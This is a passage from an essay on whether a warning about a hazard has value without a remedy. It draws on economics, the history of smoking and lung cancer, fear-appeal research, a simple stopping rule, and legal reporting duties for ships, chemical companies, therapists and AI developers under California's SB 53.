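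The argument also doesn't show that things should stay as they are. The judge who has heard only the first singer has no grounds for giving her the prize either. Something better may exist even if the critic hasn't described it, and stopping is often a real alternative that nobody has to invent. Williamson's rule favours existing arrangements only because he chose to put the burden of proof on the challenger. Geuss objects to that choice when the people under criticism make it for themselves.

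A critic who proposes a solution may still commit what Demsetz called the nirvana fallacy, which is comparing an existing arrangement with an ideal rather than a real alternative. The solution may itself be an untested ideal. McGinnis and Stippich (2024) apply this criticism to antitrust remedies and argue that the market may be the better option despite its flaws. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, argues that Demsetz's own 1967 paper on property rights was a perfect example of the approach he condemned two years later. If a manager insists that every complaint come with a solution, employees will probably supply solutions, but many will be untested.

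Arrow had thought about the alternative more than the story of the singers suggests. He discussed how a government would decide how much to spend on research and how it could ensure that researchers used the money well, and he cited a colleague's argument that governments were biased against risky projects. Demsetz acknowledged this but complained that it hadn't led Arrow to reconsider his verdict on the market. In an essay for *Dissent* magazine, Arrow wrote that the impulse to change begins when people see a present wrong and imagine something better, and that they must then check whether the change is feasible. The person who notices the wrong doesn't have to be the one who does this checking.

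The colleague was the economist C. J. Hitch, whose comments appeared in the same volume as Arrow's paper. Hitch was unhappy with the way the US Air Force bought aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes at their own expense and the military tested them against one another. By 1962 the Air Force usually chose between drawings and then paid the winner's costs plus a fee, so companies risked nothing and tended to promise too much. Hitch wrote that it "does no good simply to inveigh" against this system without a practical alternative.

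But he didn't have one. He suggested that some form of risk sharing might be part of the answer, and said the problem needed an "economics invention", or more probably several. He also called the inefficiencies serious and asked economists to give them much more attention. This is very close to a bare warning, and it is sensible to use such a warning to ask others to look for a remedy.

### What a bare warning is worth

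A calculation can test the claim that a warning does no good without a remedy. Suppose an activity is worth 20 each time, but one time in ten a hazard causes a loss of 100. A person who carries on blindly gains an average of 10 each time, which is 20 minus an average loss of 10.

Now suppose this person gets a warning whenever the hazard is present and never when it is absent. Their only response is to stop, which is worth 0. Nine times out of ten they carry on and get 20, and on the tenth they stop. The average is 18, so the warning alone has added 8.

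Then someone invents a remedy that costs 5 and removes the hazard completely. On the tenth occasion the person can now carry on and get 15 instead of stopping. The average rises from 18 to 19.5, a gain of 1.5. The warning was worth more because it prevented a loss of 100, while the remedy only rescued an activity worth 20 that the person would otherwise have given up.

| What the person has | What they do | Average value |
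|---|---|---|
| No warning, no remedy | Carry on every time | 10 |
| Remedy only | Pay for the remedy every time | 15 |
| Warning only | Stop when the warning comes | 18 |
| Warning and remedy | Pay for the remedy when the warning comes | 19.5 |

The credit depends partly on whether the warning or the remedy comes first. Someone who has the remedy but can't tell when the hazard is present can use it every time, as drivers do with seat belts. In that case, the remedy adds 5 and a later warning adds 4.5.

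The value of the activity makes a bigger difference. If it is worth 60 instead of 20, carrying on blindly gives an average of 50, the bare warning raises this to 54, and the remedy raises it to 59.5. The remedy now adds 5.5, more than the 4 added by the warning. If the activity is worth more than 100, carrying on makes sense even when the hazard is certain, so a warning that only gives the option of stopping adds nothing.

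Different estimates of what language models are worth may explain part of the quarrel on Hacker News in June 2026. Someone who thinks the models are enormously valuable will see little use in a warning if the only response is to stop using them, while someone who thinks they are worth little will see less need for a remedy. Both could be reasoning correctly from their own estimates, in which case they would do better to argue about how valuable the models are.

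Anyone who hears the warning in the example also learns when the hazard is present. A critic who can say only that there is a one-in-ten chance of it every time doesn't change the decision, because carrying on is still worth 10 on average and stopping is worth 0. Such a general warning would change the decision only if the chance were above one in five. The participant who disliked security teams that merely announce that other teams "could be flawed" had a good point about warnings of this kind.

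Even a perfect warning is worthless to someone who can't stop, avoid the hazard or seek a remedy. That person still loses 100 on the tenth occasion, an average of 10 per occasion. BP's directors claim to be in roughly this position, which is another reason to warn someone who can act.

The warning becomes useful again if someone can look for a remedy. Suppose the person can't stop, but a search prompted by the warning finds the remedy half the time. If searching has no downside, the average rises from 10 to 14.75. The critic deserves some of the credit, even though somebody else found the remedy. Who ought to search is a separate question.

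False alarms make warnings less valuable. Suppose a hazard is present on 10 of 100 occasions, and an alarm sounds on all 10 but also on 30 safe ones. A person who stops at every alarm stops 40 times and carries on safely 60 times, for an average payoff of 12. Ignoring the alarms gives an average of 10, so obeying them is still slightly better even though three-quarters are false. With 40 false alarms, the average from obeying also falls to 10 and the benefit disappears. Real people may stop listening well before that point, and then true alarms do no good either.

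A remedy that involves only a small loss is especially useful when warnings are unreliable, because the person loses 5 on a false alarm instead of 20. With 30 false alarms, using the remedy at every alarm raises the average from 12 to 18. A critic who has no remedy could also raise the average to 18 by checking the warnings carefully enough to eliminate all 30 false alarms.

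## Smoking and lung cancer: what a warning does without a remedy

The smoking analogy from the June 2026 thread has a real history. Richard Doll, a doctor, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, did more than almost anyone to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, but they did not provide a safe way to smoke. Others spent decades looking for one. The history is therefore a rough test of what a warning can do alone and what a remedy adds.

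### The 1950 study

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought this was mostly better diagnosis. Others suspected tobacco, or fumes from cars, factories and coal fires. Richard Doll said in a magazine interview (Wagstaff, 2004, *Richard Doll*) that he would have bet on roads and motorcars.

In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill compared 709 lung-cancer patients from twenty London hospitals with 709 patients who had other diseases. The interviewers matched each lung-cancer patient with someone of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital. Anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker. In *Sir Austin Bradford Hill, CBE FRS in interview with Max Blythe* (Blythe, 2012), Hill said he had padded the questionnaire with questions about fried food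 and gas cookers so that patients would not guess what interested him.

Among the men, 2 of the 649 lung-cancer patients (0.3%) were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 in the comparison group (4.2%). The gap in percentages is small because nearly all the men smoked, but the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high for those with lung cancer. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on only two non-smokers in the lung-cancer group. Among the women, 31.7% of the lung-cancer patients and 53.3% of the comparison group were non-smokers. The patients with lung cancer had also smoked more. Among male smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer had smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the comparison group.

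The interviewers usually knew which patients were thought to have lung cancer, so they might have unintentionally recorded heavier smoking for those patients. Doll and Hill checked for this bias by looking at 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have the disease. These patients' recorded smoking habits resembled those of the other patients without lung cancer, which suggests that the interviewers had not exaggerated.

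Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing lung cancer, but they did not advise anyone to stop or propose a safer cigarette. They came closest to a remedy when they discussed arsenic, which other researchers had found in tobacco smoke and which might have come from insecticides. They noted that if arsenic was responsible, the tobacco itself might not be the danger. In that case, farmers could have solved the problem by changing what they sprayed.

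They had no evidence about which substance caused the cancer, though. Anyone can tell smokers to quit without knowing that, but a manufacturer must identify the harmful substance to deliberately remove it from a cigarette.

### Whose job it was to give advice

Hill thought advising the public was not his job. Smith and Stewart (2017), in *Academic advocacy in public health*, quote his recollection from 1971 that a researcher with positive results "had no part to play in telling the public" about them, and still less in telling people how to behave. He thought any education aimed at changing habits smacked of propaganda. Hill published his findings for other doctors, but he did not accept a duty to report them to smokers, let alone a duty to supply a remedy.

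Doll gave no advice for the first thirty years, for a different reason. He told Wagstaff that a scientist must always be ready to change their mind, and that telling people what to do would commit him to an opinion. By the time of the interview he was willing to say that people shouldn't smoke, because the evidence was so well established that he no longer worried about being prejudiced.

A good argument against requiring critics to supply solutions is that someone who has publicly promoted a remedy has a reputation to lose if the hazard turns out to be smaller than they thought. But Doll's rule would be dangerous if everyone followed it, since someone has to give advice before thirty years have passed.

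Hill doubted that quitting would help, because smokers might already have done too much damage to their bodies. When somebody at a cocktail party accused him of wanting to stop people smoking, he replied that it was "a matter of indifference" to him. He would record their deaths either way, and he wanted to know whether stopping did any good.

Hill and Doll began a second study in 1951, asking Britain's doctors about their smoking and then tracking their deaths. About 40,000 doctors answered. Within two and a half years, 37 of them had died of lung cancer, but no non-smokers had. A high proportion of doctors gave up smoking, and Hill was surprised to see that quitting helped. He and Doll had provided evidence that an obvious remedy worked, though they had not invented it.

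They left it to others to act on their results. Berridge (2007), in *Smoking and the sea change in public health, 1945-2007*, writes that they did not press the results on policy makers because they preferred to keep science and politics separate. In 1956 a colleague urged the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, to make a statement about smoking. Its president, Lord Brain, declined because he thought every doctor must already know the facts and doubted that advising the public was the college's role.

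His successor was keener, and the college published a report in 1962. According to Berridge (2007), in *Medicine and the Public*, it set out seven possible actions for the government:

- educating the public
- restricting sales to children
- restricting advertising
- raising taxes
- publishing the tar and nicotine content of cigarettes
- restricting smoking in public places
- opening clinics for people who wanted to quit

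Most of these required knowledge of advertising, tax or education, fields in which Doll and Hill had no special expertise. The committee consulted Doll about the science.

Twelve years was a long time to wait for a list of remedies. Doll and Hill might have saved lives by campaigning, and it is fair to fault them for not doing so. But a list of remedies in their 1950 paper would not have met the government's main concerns. Berridge, in *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection*, describes a chief medical officer who wanted evidence that was not "purely statistical", and a Treasury that feared losing money. Tobacco tax supplied 16% of central government revenue in 1950. Harold Macmillan, then chancellor, wrote in his diary that if people came to believe smoking would give them cancer, it would be the end of the Budget.

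Officials were also wary of researchers who seemed to want people to stop smoking. Ernst Wynder, an American who had reached results similar to Doll and Hill's, visited the Ministry of Health in 1953. A civil servant described him as far gone in enthusiasm, and had heard that he was a revivalist preacher's son who had inherited his father's dislike of tobacco. The civil servant's reaction shows why Doll and Hill's silence about remedies may have made their warning more credible, though neither Wynder's enthusiasm nor his background had any bearing on whether his figures were right.

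### The search for a safer cigarette

The tobacco companies did look for a way to let people go on smoking. In 1953 the British companies offered £250,000 over seven years for research into the link with lung cancer and into ways of removing the harmful parts of tobacco once they were identified. The government accepted the money and passed it to the Medical Research Council. Berridge writes that Imperial, the largest company, saw its role as working with the government to make a cleaner product.

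Filters seemed promising. British manufacturers had introduced them in the late 1940s to save tobacco and money after a tax increase, but filters became popular in the 1950s as evidence about cancer accumulated. Smoking machines collected less tar and nicotine from filtered cigarettes than from unfiltered ones. *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* recounts that in 1966 the US Public Health Service judged that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine would probably be less harmful. This was reasonable, since people who smoked less had a lower risk of lung cancer.

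From 1967 to 1980 the US National Cancer Institute ran a programme with tobacco industry scientists to develop a "less hazardous cigarette", according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *'Safer smoking' debates need to be informed by history, warn health experts*. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the institute invited tobacco companies to join its planning committee because it believed they wanted to sell safer cigarettes, knew things about the product that its own staff didn't, and would have to put any solution into practice.

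That is a sensible way to divide the work between the people who find a hazard and those who can fix it. It failed partly because smokers wanted nicotine, and when each puff of the new cigarettes contained less of it, they took deeper and more frequent puffs than the testing machines did.

The design of the cigarettes made this easy. In CancerNetwork's *Switching to Low-Tar Cigarettes Fails to Reduce Risk of Tobacco-Related Diseases*, David Burns, senior editor of a government review of the evidence, explains that manufacturers put tiny holes in the filter. When a machine puffed the cigarette, air entering through the holes diluted the smoke. Smokers who drew harder got much more smoke, and they could also block the holes with their lips or fingers.

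Suppose a machine measures 1 milligram of nicotine from an ordinary cigarette and half a milligram from a "light" one. A smoker used to 1 milligram can get it from the light cigarette by drawing twice as much smoke as the machine did. That also brings in roughly twice as much tar as the machine measured, so the smoker may be no better off.

The National Cancer Institute published the government review, *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13*, in 2001. According to the review, health authorities had dramatically underestimated manufacturers' ability to make cigarettes that gave low machine readings but delivered much higher doses to smokers. The institute's summary, *Low-Tar Cigarettes*, reported no evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. Cancer rates had fallen because fewer people smoked, as Internet Scout's *Risks associated with smoking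 cigarettes with low machine measured yields* noted when the review came out.

A remedy that doesn't work can be worse than no remedy. A worried smoker who might have quit could buy light cigarettes instead and feel that they had dealt with the problem. The health authorities had assumed that an alternative would work before anyone had examined it properly, which is an error Demsetz described in economic policy.

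The companies also had a reason not to succeed. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013) write in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* that the search for a safe cigarette waned in the 1980s because of technical failures and company lawyers' worries. Selling one cigarette as safer would make it easier to sue the company over its others. So the maker of a hazardous product is often best placed to fix it, but a fix may amount to an admission the company would prefer to avoid.

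### What happened when people stopped

Smoking in Britain fell a great deal although there was no safe cigarette. The share of men who smoked in 1950 comes from Kinlen (2005), *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*, and the approximate shares for 1962 come from the Royal College of Physicians' *Fifty years smoking and health* (2012). The later figures, from Berridge (2002), *Post war smoking policy in the UK*, count only cigarette smokers, so the rows are not exactly comparable.

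| Year | Men who smoked | Women who smoked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 80% | Not given | Kinlen |
| 1962 | 70% | 40% | Royal College of Physicians |
| 1974 | 51% | 41% | Berridge |
| 1998 | 28% | 26% | Berridge |

By 2023 the share of all adults who smoked was down to about 12%, according to the Office for National Statistics.

The original warning was only partly responsible for this. The government banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965, warnings appeared on packets in 1971, and smoking in enclosed public places became illegal in England in 2007. Taxes went up, and doctors began to offer nicotine patches and gum. But these measures depended on people believing that smoking was dangerous, and since they all aimed to reduce smoking, none required a safe cigarette.

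The warning helped some people much more than others. About 40% of women in every social class smoked in the 1960s. By the early 1990s the figure was 13% in the highest social groups, 35% in the lowest, and 60% among lone mothers. Nearly everyone had access to information about the danger by then, so people who kept smoking probably needed something else, such as treatment for addiction or a less stressful life. This is the best evidence from the history of smoking for the view that a warning is not enough.

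E-cigarettes later gave some of these people another option. They heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine, without burning tobacco. The Chinese pharmacist Hon Lik developed the modern version in 2003, twelve years after Hill's death. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, has pooled the trials of e-cigarettes as a way to stop smoking. The January 2025 version of its review, *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, by Nicola Lindson and colleagues, covered 90 studies with about 29,000 participants. The reviewers were highly confident that e-cigarettes with nicotine helped more people quit than patches or gum did. They estimated that 8 to 11 out of every 100 people would quit with e-cigarettes, compared with 6 using patches or gum.

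This is a partial remedy. Most people in both groups went on smoking, and the trials followed people for two years at most, so they can't rule out harms that take decades to appear. The remedy is still an improvement for smokers whom fifty years of warnings had not persuaded to quit. Doll and Hill could hardly have produced it, and if they had withheld their results until somebody did, many of the people who quit in the meantime would have kept smoking.

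### Warnings that come with advice

Experiments, unlike history, can test whether the same warning works better with a remedy attached. In an early experiment at Yale University, reported in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior* (1965), Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave students a booklet about the dangers of tetanus and urged them to get a free vaccination on campus. Some students also received a map showing the health centre and a request to plan when they would go. About 28% of these students got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who received only the warning and the general advice. None of the students who received the map and the planning advice without a frightening warning got vaccinated.

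The groups were small, but the result is interesting because everyone knew the remedy. The map made it easier to use. The students who got the map without the warning had no particular reason to go, so the warning and the practical advice each depended on the other.

Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled a much larger body of research in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), covering 248 groups of participants and 27,372 people. A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by describing the harm that may come to them. The researchers compared people who received one with people who received a milder message or none. Across measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

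The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could do what it recommended and that doing so would work, and 0.21 when it did not. The average person who received a warning with this reassurance scored higher than about 67% of the comparison group, compared with about 58% for a warning without it.

So a message was about twice as effective with the reassurance, but still had some effect without it. Tannenbaum and colleagues also looked for conditions in which fear appeals backfired and found none. These results count against the claim that a warning without a remedy is useless, and also against the view that critics who hope to change what people do needn't concern themselves with remedies.

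The comparison is limited because the messages with and without reassurance mostly came from different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Most of the messages also concerned steps people could take for their own health, such as using sunscreen or getting a test. In those cases the remedy already existed, and the message only had to make it seem achievable. We can't infer from these results whether an engineer pays more attention to a fault report that proposes a new design. Nor does the person who finds the hazard have to be the one who writes the advice. A health department could write the leaflet using Doll and Hill's figures.

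### Solutions that people dislike

Adding a remedy can also make a warning less believable. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested this in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In one experiment, they gave Americans a scientific forecast of global warming this century, along with a proposed policy to address it. Some participants read about government regulation, such as a carbon tax, while others read about a policy that relied on the free market and new green technology.

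Everyone saw the same forecast, but only 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the proposed solution was regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. Democrats' beliefs hardly depended on the policy. In another experiment, people who supported gun control played down violent burglaries when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. People on both sides seemed to doubt the problem because they disliked the remedy.

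The percentages come from a single experiment and could easily differ in another. But in a related study of more than 1,900 participants, *“Don't Tell Me What to Do”* (2020), Risa Palm, Toby Bolsen and Justin Kingsland found that people who read messages about changing their own behaviour to limit climate change became less willing to act and less inclined to trust climate scientists.

Ronald Fisher, one of the most important statisticians of the century, publicly attacked Doll and Hill's conclusions, arguing that a correlation did not prove that smoking caused cancer. He also strongly opposed publicity against smoking, because he thought people should get the data and make up their own minds. Berridge writes that he criticised Doll and Hill only after an article in the *British Medical Journal* had said that people should be discouraged from smoking. Fisher also advised a tobacco industry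 committee, so it is hard to know how much his dislike of this remedy affected his view of the evidence.

These findings count against the view that a warning must include a solution. If a critic of language models recommends abandoning them, people who like using them may doubt that the models do any harm. The same facts may get a fairer hearing if the critic recommends better documentation instead. But choosing a remedy because it is popular is also risky, since light cigarettes were very popular and did not make smoking safer. The other option is to publish the evidence first, as Doll and Hill did, and let people argue about solutions separately.

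### How far language models resemble cigarettes

The commenter who brought up smoking was right about the main point. Doll and Hill's research was extremely valuable even though it didn't offer smokers a safe way to keep smoking, and the people who later looked for one mostly failed. Rejecting the 1950 paper for lacking a solution would have been a serious mistake.

The comparison is less convincing as a defence of any particular warning about language models, because the evidence about smoking was so specific. Doll and Hill named one disease and one habit, and found that the risk increased with the amount people smoked. Others repeated the work many times. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* summarises the studies behind the American government's 1964 report, including seven that followed people over time. In those seven, smokers died of lung cancer at an average of 10.8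 times the rate of non-smokers.

The evidence in the Stochastic Parrots paper varied by hazard. Some of it came from measurements, such as those of BERT's bias, but measuring a model's output is not the same as measuring harm to a person. Researchers could get closer to what Doll and Hill did by following people whose job applications a model had sorted and comparing them with similar applicants whom a person had assessed. A critic who cites smoking to avoid having to offer a remedy should expect to be asked for this kind of evidence.

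The benefits are different too. Smokers enjoy cigarettes, and many feel worse when they try to stop, but smoking isn't useful for much else. Language models write software, help with research and answer questions for more than a billion people. People would lose more by giving them up, which strengthens the case for seeking a remedy. The participant who found the smoking analogy unhelpful could have made this point, but it doesn't make a warning about the models less true. Whether a slow-building harm can justify stopping is a separate question.

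Smokers can also protect themselves by quitting, though many find it very hard. Someone who never uses a language model can still lose a job opportunity because an employer's model rated them wrongly, or live near a power station that supplies a data centre. In this respect language models are more like air pollution than smoking. The Royal College's committee had meant to cover pollution in its 1962 report too, but left it out, partly because individuals could avoid smoking but not dirty air. Its separate report on pollution did not appear until the early 1970s.

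For harms like these, advice to the public is much less useful, and a critic has more reason to address the companies or the government. Londoners in the 1950s could not escape their neighbours' coal smoke by putting out their own fires. Parliament had to restrict smoke for everyone, which it began to do with the Clean Air Act of 1956.

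## Acute and chronic harms, and laws with two deadlines

The coal smoke that Parliament began to restrict in 1956 did both chronic and acute harm. It damaged Londoners' lungs winter after winter, and officials at the time estimated that a five-day smog in December 1952 killed about 4,000 people. The participant in the June 2026 thread who wanted solutions thought acute harm called for stopping the activity at once, chronic harm called for continuing it while people looked for a remedy, and harm of both kinds called for stopping it and repairing the damage.

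On this view, Londoners should have put out their fires during the smog of December 1952, but the weather was cold and many families had no other heating. Parliament's remedy took years. Under it, councils could declare areas where chimneys must not smoke, and homeowners there could reclaim most of the cost of converting their fireplaces. Cigarette smoking is the reverse case, a chronic harm that people reduced mainly by stopping.

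The view is still partly sensible. If people are getting hurt quickly, there is no time to design a remedy first, but if the harm is slow, a few months spent looking for one may do little damage. How much damage the delay does depends on the length of the search as well as the speed of the harm.

### Where toxicologists draw the line

The Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR) assesses dangers to health around hazardous waste sites in the United States. Its *Glossary* defines an acute exposure as one lasting up to 14 days and a chronic exposure as one lasting 365 days or more. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls exposures between those lengths "intermediate" in *What are the terms used to describe the length of exposure*, a page for people living near a train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio. Someone who has drunk contaminated water for three months has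 had an intermediate exposure, for which the participant's view includes no advice.

Other agencies use different cut-offs. Guidance from FEMA, the American disaster agency, uses EPA definitions in which an acute exposure lasts 24 hours or less and a chronic one lasts more than 30 days. The three months of contaminated water would count as chronic. These cut-offs are conventions that help in comparing a person's exposure with studies of a similar length. They don't mark any particular change in the body on day 15 or day 31.

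These periods also measure exposure, and a short exposure can cause a slow disease. Survivors of the atomic bombs in 1945 received much of their radiation within seconds, and some developed cancer decades later. That harm is neither acute nor chronic as defined at the start, because the exposure was short but the effect was slow. If a machine were giving people such doses today, its operators should switch it off at once. It would be urgent because they could prevent further exposure, however long the cancers took to appear.

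### Emergencies and lasting misery

Philosophers have debated whether people have stronger duties to those in an emergency than to those whose suffering goes on for years. Peter Unger compared two cases in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). In one, a person on the way to give a lecture sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and could save the child by wading in and getting muddy. In the other, someone throws away a letter from UNICEF asking for $100, knowing that more than thirty children will die without the money.

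Most people judge someone who walks past the child drowning in the pond much more harshly than someone who ignores the letter from UNICEF. One possible justification is that the drowning is an emergency, while the children UNICEF helps have been in a bad situation for years. Unger considered this difference along with several others, such as distance, and argued that they did not justify judging the cases so differently. A child who dies after years of hunger loses at least as much as one who drowns.

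Jennifer Rubenstein examined the same issue for aid organisations in "Distribution and Emergency" (2007). These organisations have to divide their money between sudden disasters and long-standing poverty, which may kill just as many people. One argument for favouring disasters is that brief help may return people to lives they were managing well before, while poverty is likely to need help for much longer. Where that is true, it is a good reason to favour disasters, but only because the money achieves more there. Sometimes the money would achieve more if spent on a cheap vaccine for a disease that kills children every year than on an expensive airlift after an earthquake.

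The pond is also unusual because only one person can help. When harm builds up over years, there is usually time to work out whose job it is to deal with it. In an emergency there may not be time, so a passer-by can acquire a duty that would normally belong to a lifeguard or a parent.

### A rule for when to stop

A simple rule can test the participant's view. Suppose an activity does harm *h* every month and brings benefit *b*, and a remedy that removes the harm will be ready in *T* months. Stopping until then avoids the harm but also loses the benefit. It also has a one-off cost, *c*, for shutting down and starting again. If people measure everything in the same units, they should stop when

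(*h* − *b*)*T* > *c*

The left side is the net saving from stopping for *T* months. The table shows the results when *b* is 2 and *c* is 6.

| Harm per month | Months until the remedy | Net saving before the cost of stopping | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | No |
| 10 | 12 | 96 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4 | No |

The first and last rows contradict the participant's view. The slow harm justifies stopping when the remedy is a year away, and the fast harm doesn't when engineers can fix it in two weeks. Speed still matters a great deal, since stopping becomes worthwhile when the remedy is more than six months away for the slow harm, but only about three weeks for the fast one.

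Under this rule, if a critic has no remedy and knows of nobody who is close to one, *T* is probably large, which strengthens the case for stopping. If no remedy will ever arrive, any harm greater than the benefit eventually justifies stopping. A critic's failure to suggest a fix is therefore a poor reason for carrying on, unless the benefits are greater than the harm.

People often misjudge *T*, which is particularly dangerous when harm is chronic. Suppose a company responsible for the slow harm promises a remedy in four months. If the promise is reliable, carrying on is the right decision, because the net loss will be 4, compared with 6 for stopping. But four months later the company makes the same promise, and then makes it again. Each decision to carry on looks reasonable, and no single month is bad enough to make anyone reconsider, yet after a year the loss is 12, twice the loss from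 stopping. One protection is to set a date at the beginning and stop if the remedy isn't ready by then. Security researchers use deadlines for a similar purpose when they report software flaws.

People can also apply the rule to one use of a technology at a time. Stopping all progress on language models would mean giving up enormous benefits, but an employer whose model unfairly rejects job applicants could go back to having staff read the applications. The harm is chronic and stopping would sacrifice fairly little, so the employer may well have good reason to stop, even if everyone else keeps using language models.

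### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats harm that can be undone, such as a bank overcharging its customers, the same as harm that can't, such as a death. Giving deaths a much higher value of *h* solves part of this problem, but it doesn't account for uncertainty about how large the danger is. People who stop can usually start again if they learn that the danger was small, though they will have lost some of the benefit. If they carry on and the danger turns out to be large, they may be unable to repair the damage. This is a reason to stop on weaker evidence when the possible harm is permanent. It doesn't always favour stopping, because stopping can also do permanent harm, as when a hospital withdraws a drug that was keeping patients alive.

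Delayed symptoms make *h* hard to measure. It should be the harm that each month's activity will eventually cause, but people tend to count only the harm they can see. Suppose a dust causes cancer twenty years after workers breathe it. For the first twenty years there is no visible harm and there seems to be no reason to stop. If the factory closes when the first cases appear, new cases will keep appearing for another twenty years. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, but mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, still kills more than 2,000 people there a year.

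Adding up harms and benefits also hides who gets which. If a factory brings its owners and customers a benefit of 12 a month and does harm of 10 to its neighbours, then under the rule it should never stop, because the total benefit is greater than the total harm. The neighbours could reasonably object that they get nothing from it. The owners could pay them 10 a month and still come out ahead, but the rule doesn't require them to. Anyone who thinks that nobody may harm others without their consent will reject the calculation altogether.

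Someone who discovers a hazard often knows something about *h* but very little about the other numbers. The operator knows more about the benefits and the cost of stopping, and engineers may have the best estimate of when a remedy will be ready. It would make sense for a law to require the discoverer to report the harm and leave the other numbers to someone else.

### Ships and icebergs

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) has a rule like this for ships' masters, or captains. Governments adopted the first version of the convention in 1914, after the *Titanic* hit an iceberg and sank. Under the current requirements, set out in the Government of Canada's *Danger Message Reporting*, a master who meets dangerous ice, an abandoned ship or any other direct danger to navigation must use every available means to tell nearby ships and the nearest coastal states. An earlier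 version of the rule, reprinted in a schedule to South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*, says the master is "bound to communicate the information by all the means at his disposal".

A warning about ice must include the type of ice, its position and when the crew last saw it. Canada's sample message gives a large iceberg's position, the time and the ship's name. Neither version sets a deadline in hours for these warnings or requires the master who sends one to do anything about the iceberg. The 1974 convention required other ships with ice reported near their course to slow down at night or steer clear, and governments share the cost of a patrol that looks for ice in the North Atlantic.

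A ship that has created the danger must do more to warn others. If freight containers fall overboard, the master must also tell the country where the ship is registered. As soon as it is safe and practicable, the crew must inspect the ship thoroughly and count the missing containers, and the master must send a final message with the verified number. A master who only sees another ship's containers drifting must tell the nearest coastal state when and where they were seen and how many there were. These rules don't require either ship to recover the containers.

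### Chemical companies

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act imposes a similar duty for chemicals. According to EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*, companies that make, import, process or distribute a chemical must tell EPA immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. EPA normally interprets "immediately" as within 30 days. Companies have up to 90 days to report some non-emergency contamination, but they must report emergencies by telephone at once.

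Under the agency's guidance in the Federal Register (2003), companies should not wait for conclusive proof before reporting, and should send preliminary results from unfinished studies where appropriate. When they decide whether a risk is substantial, they must ignore the chemical's benefits and the cost of restricting it. In terms of the stopping rule, the company has to report on *h* without considering *b* or *c*. This prevents a company from using a product's value as a reason to keep its danger secret.

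Under the guidance, contamination counts as an emergency if its pattern, extent and amount seriously threaten people with harms such as death, birth defects or cancer. A chemical spill could therefore require an immediate telephone call even if the cancers would take twenty years to appear. This test is better than the participant's because officials may still be able to keep people away from the spill.

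Under Section 8(e), companies must report information but don't have to propose a remedy. Other parts of the Act allow EPA to restrict or ban a chemical. Companies that fail to report can still face large penalties. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties after EPA accused it of withholding information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, including evidence from 1981 that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby.

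A university researcher who discovers the same danger has no duty under section 8(e) but can send EPA a voluntary notice. EPA expects about 552 required reports a year, each taking about 50 hours, and only 5 voluntary ones. The system therefore relies heavily on companies, which have the most information about their chemicals and the most to lose by revealing it. The small number of voluntary notices doesn't mean that outsiders keep quiet, because academics can publish their findings in a journal instead.

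### A patient who threatens someone

A duty that goes beyond reporting comes from a murder in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a psychologist at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him and let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months after revealing his plan.

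Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the state's Supreme Court held that when a therapist determines, or should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps, and the court set no deadline for acting.

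This is closer to a duty to remedy than anything in SOLAS or section 8(e), but the court based it on the special relationship between therapist and patient, not on how fast the harm would happen. A stranger who overheard Poddar on a bus would normally have had no such legal duty. California later passed a law that lets therapists meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police about the threat, so a warning is often enough.

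William Clark, one of the dissenting judges, argued that the ruling would lead to more violence because patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts from their therapists. Any duty on people who discover hazards could similarly make hazards harder to discover. The argument is weaker for ships and chemicals because a physical hazard such as an iceberg can't conceal itself, although a company could choose not to test its products.

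### AI developers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have used more than a set amount of computing power to train an AI model. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

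The reporting form has fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally, but none for a remedy. A different section requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for mitigating catastrophic risks. They have this duty because they build the models, whether or not anyone has reported an incident. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the law doesn't require them to do so or to suggest what to do next.

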